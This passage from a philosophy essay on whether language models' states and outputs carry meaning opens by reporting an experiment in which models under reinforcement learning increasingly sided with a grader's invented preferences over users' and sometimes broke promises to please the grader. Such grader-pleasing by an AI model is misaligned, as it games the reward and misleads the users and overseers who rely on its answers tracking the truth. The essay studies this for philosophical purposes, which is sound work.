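Describing two parties with opposite preferences was important because the documents in earlier trials described only one party, and models tended to infer that others wanted the same thing. A model that adopted the grader's preference might then have been trying to please its users.

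The team ran similar tests with harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the models' tendency to side with the grader grew on average during training, though the growth was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but did less well with the model trained to please users.

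These results weaken one step in the argument from preference tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reason that if graders reward accuracy, training selects states for tracking facts. But a model can also earn the reward by tracking what the grader approves. This strategy does as well as tracking facts when the grader rewards only true answers, and better when the grader makes mistakes.

The experiment concerns what a model's behavior depends on. It doesn't show that the model's states about Warsaw are really about approval, because a model can use accurate information about the world to pursue approval. A model that breaks a promise to please its grader may have states that correctly represent both the promise and the tool. Similarly, an employee who flatters the boss may know the facts, and needs to know them to keep the story consistent.

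The experiment does provide a possible case of misrepresentation. The documents described preferences that no grader had, and the late version acted on them anyway. If some internal state now represents the grader as having those preferences, it misrepresents the grader. One could object that this state arose from predicting the invented documents, so it correctly represents their contents. But the processes that act on the state developed earlier, during reinforcement learning, when matching the grader's real preferences brought reward. On a theory like Millikan's, a state's content depends on what the processes that use it need, so this state would be about the grader and false. This remains a conjecture about the mechanism, because the experiment measured behavior and didn't locate the state.

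### Meaning in the outputs

Whether a model's sentences mean anything is a separate question from what its internal states represent. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models lack such intentions.

Their main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." Suppose Sita says this because she thinks she sees a flying mammal, but the object is a baseball bat, and everyone else can see that and takes her to mean the baseball bat. What she said still seems false, so her intention must have determined what "bat" meant. They extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, and something about the speaker has to determine which one it is in.

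The intentions need not be conscious. Sita only needs separate concepts for the two kinds of bat, one of which leads her to speak. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a language model has nothing like this. It breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each a number. The letters "bat" get the same number and the same vector whether the text is about caves or baseball.

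That is true only when the text enters the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that models learn in training to produce vectors that depend on context, so "bat" can have different vectors in the two texts later in processing. This doesn't prove that the vectors are concepts, but it removes one reason for denying it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behavior. If a model's states represent things and lead it to produce certain sentences, the model might have intentions in this undemanding sense. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument therefore depends partly on the dispute about internal states.

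They also imagine a language, English*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If people wrote texts in English* with exactly the same statistics as texts in English, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs as a model trained on English. They conclude that the outputs don't depend on what the words mean.

A defender of teleosemantics can accept the example and reject the conclusion. The two models would have identical weights but different histories, since people used "bat" for bats in one history and for something else in the other. On a historical theory, the models' states could therefore differ in content. Dennett's coin device likewise came to detect a different coin in Panama without any change to its wiring. The example refutes only the view that a model's weights alone determine what its words mean.

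Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why a chatbot's outputs are useful by comparing them to an ant's trail in the sand. If the trail happens to look like a sentence about a bat, a passerby will naturally read it as one. Readers do the same with a chatbot's answers, choosing the interpretation that makes an answer relevant and informative. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result ersatz meaning, a kind of derived content from which people can gain knowledge.

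Grindrod (2024) takes a more favorable view in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. On this account, a model's outputs may be meaningful even if its internal states don't qualify as thoughts, because sentences can get their meaning from an existing public language. People rely on public language in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss Lucy, who had never heard of Peano until she read on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. She refers to Peano because other people use the name for him.

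Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. If she gave the name to her pet aardvark, her use of it would no longer refer to the mathematician. This shows that a speaker can leave a shared practice, but it doesn't show that taking part in one always requires a further intention. A model trained to use "Peano" as everyone else does might count as taking part. Its outputs would still get their meaning from a convention among people, as the sign "%" does, and we would learn nothing from this about the model's states.

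Grindrod also doubts that preference tuning could make the difference between meaning and no meaning, since it is a "relatively marginal procedure" and models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that having content doesn't depend on being impressive, since very simple animals may have states with content while a complicated machine may have none. On their view, a small amount of training can matter if it introduces a standard that wasn't there before.

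### Going around the grounding problem

In December 2025, Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé argued that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it. Floridi's 2007 robots were meant to develop meanings from nothing. Harnad had taken a similarly strict position in a 2024 paper on ChatGPT, still holding that words need a connection to a system's own senses and movements.

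Under the Z condition, a text-trained model does not solve the problem, because it learns from sentences whose writers already understood the words, and often from the ratings of people who understand its answers.

This contradicts Coelho Mollo and Millière less directly than it seems to. They distinguish whether a state has content of its own from how it got that content. A child may learn about uranium entirely from other people and still have thoughts about it whose content doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. If a model's states are like the child's, their content is original in the same sense. But the model acquired that content from people whose words already had meaning, so even a complete account of how this happened wouldn't explain how meaning first arose.
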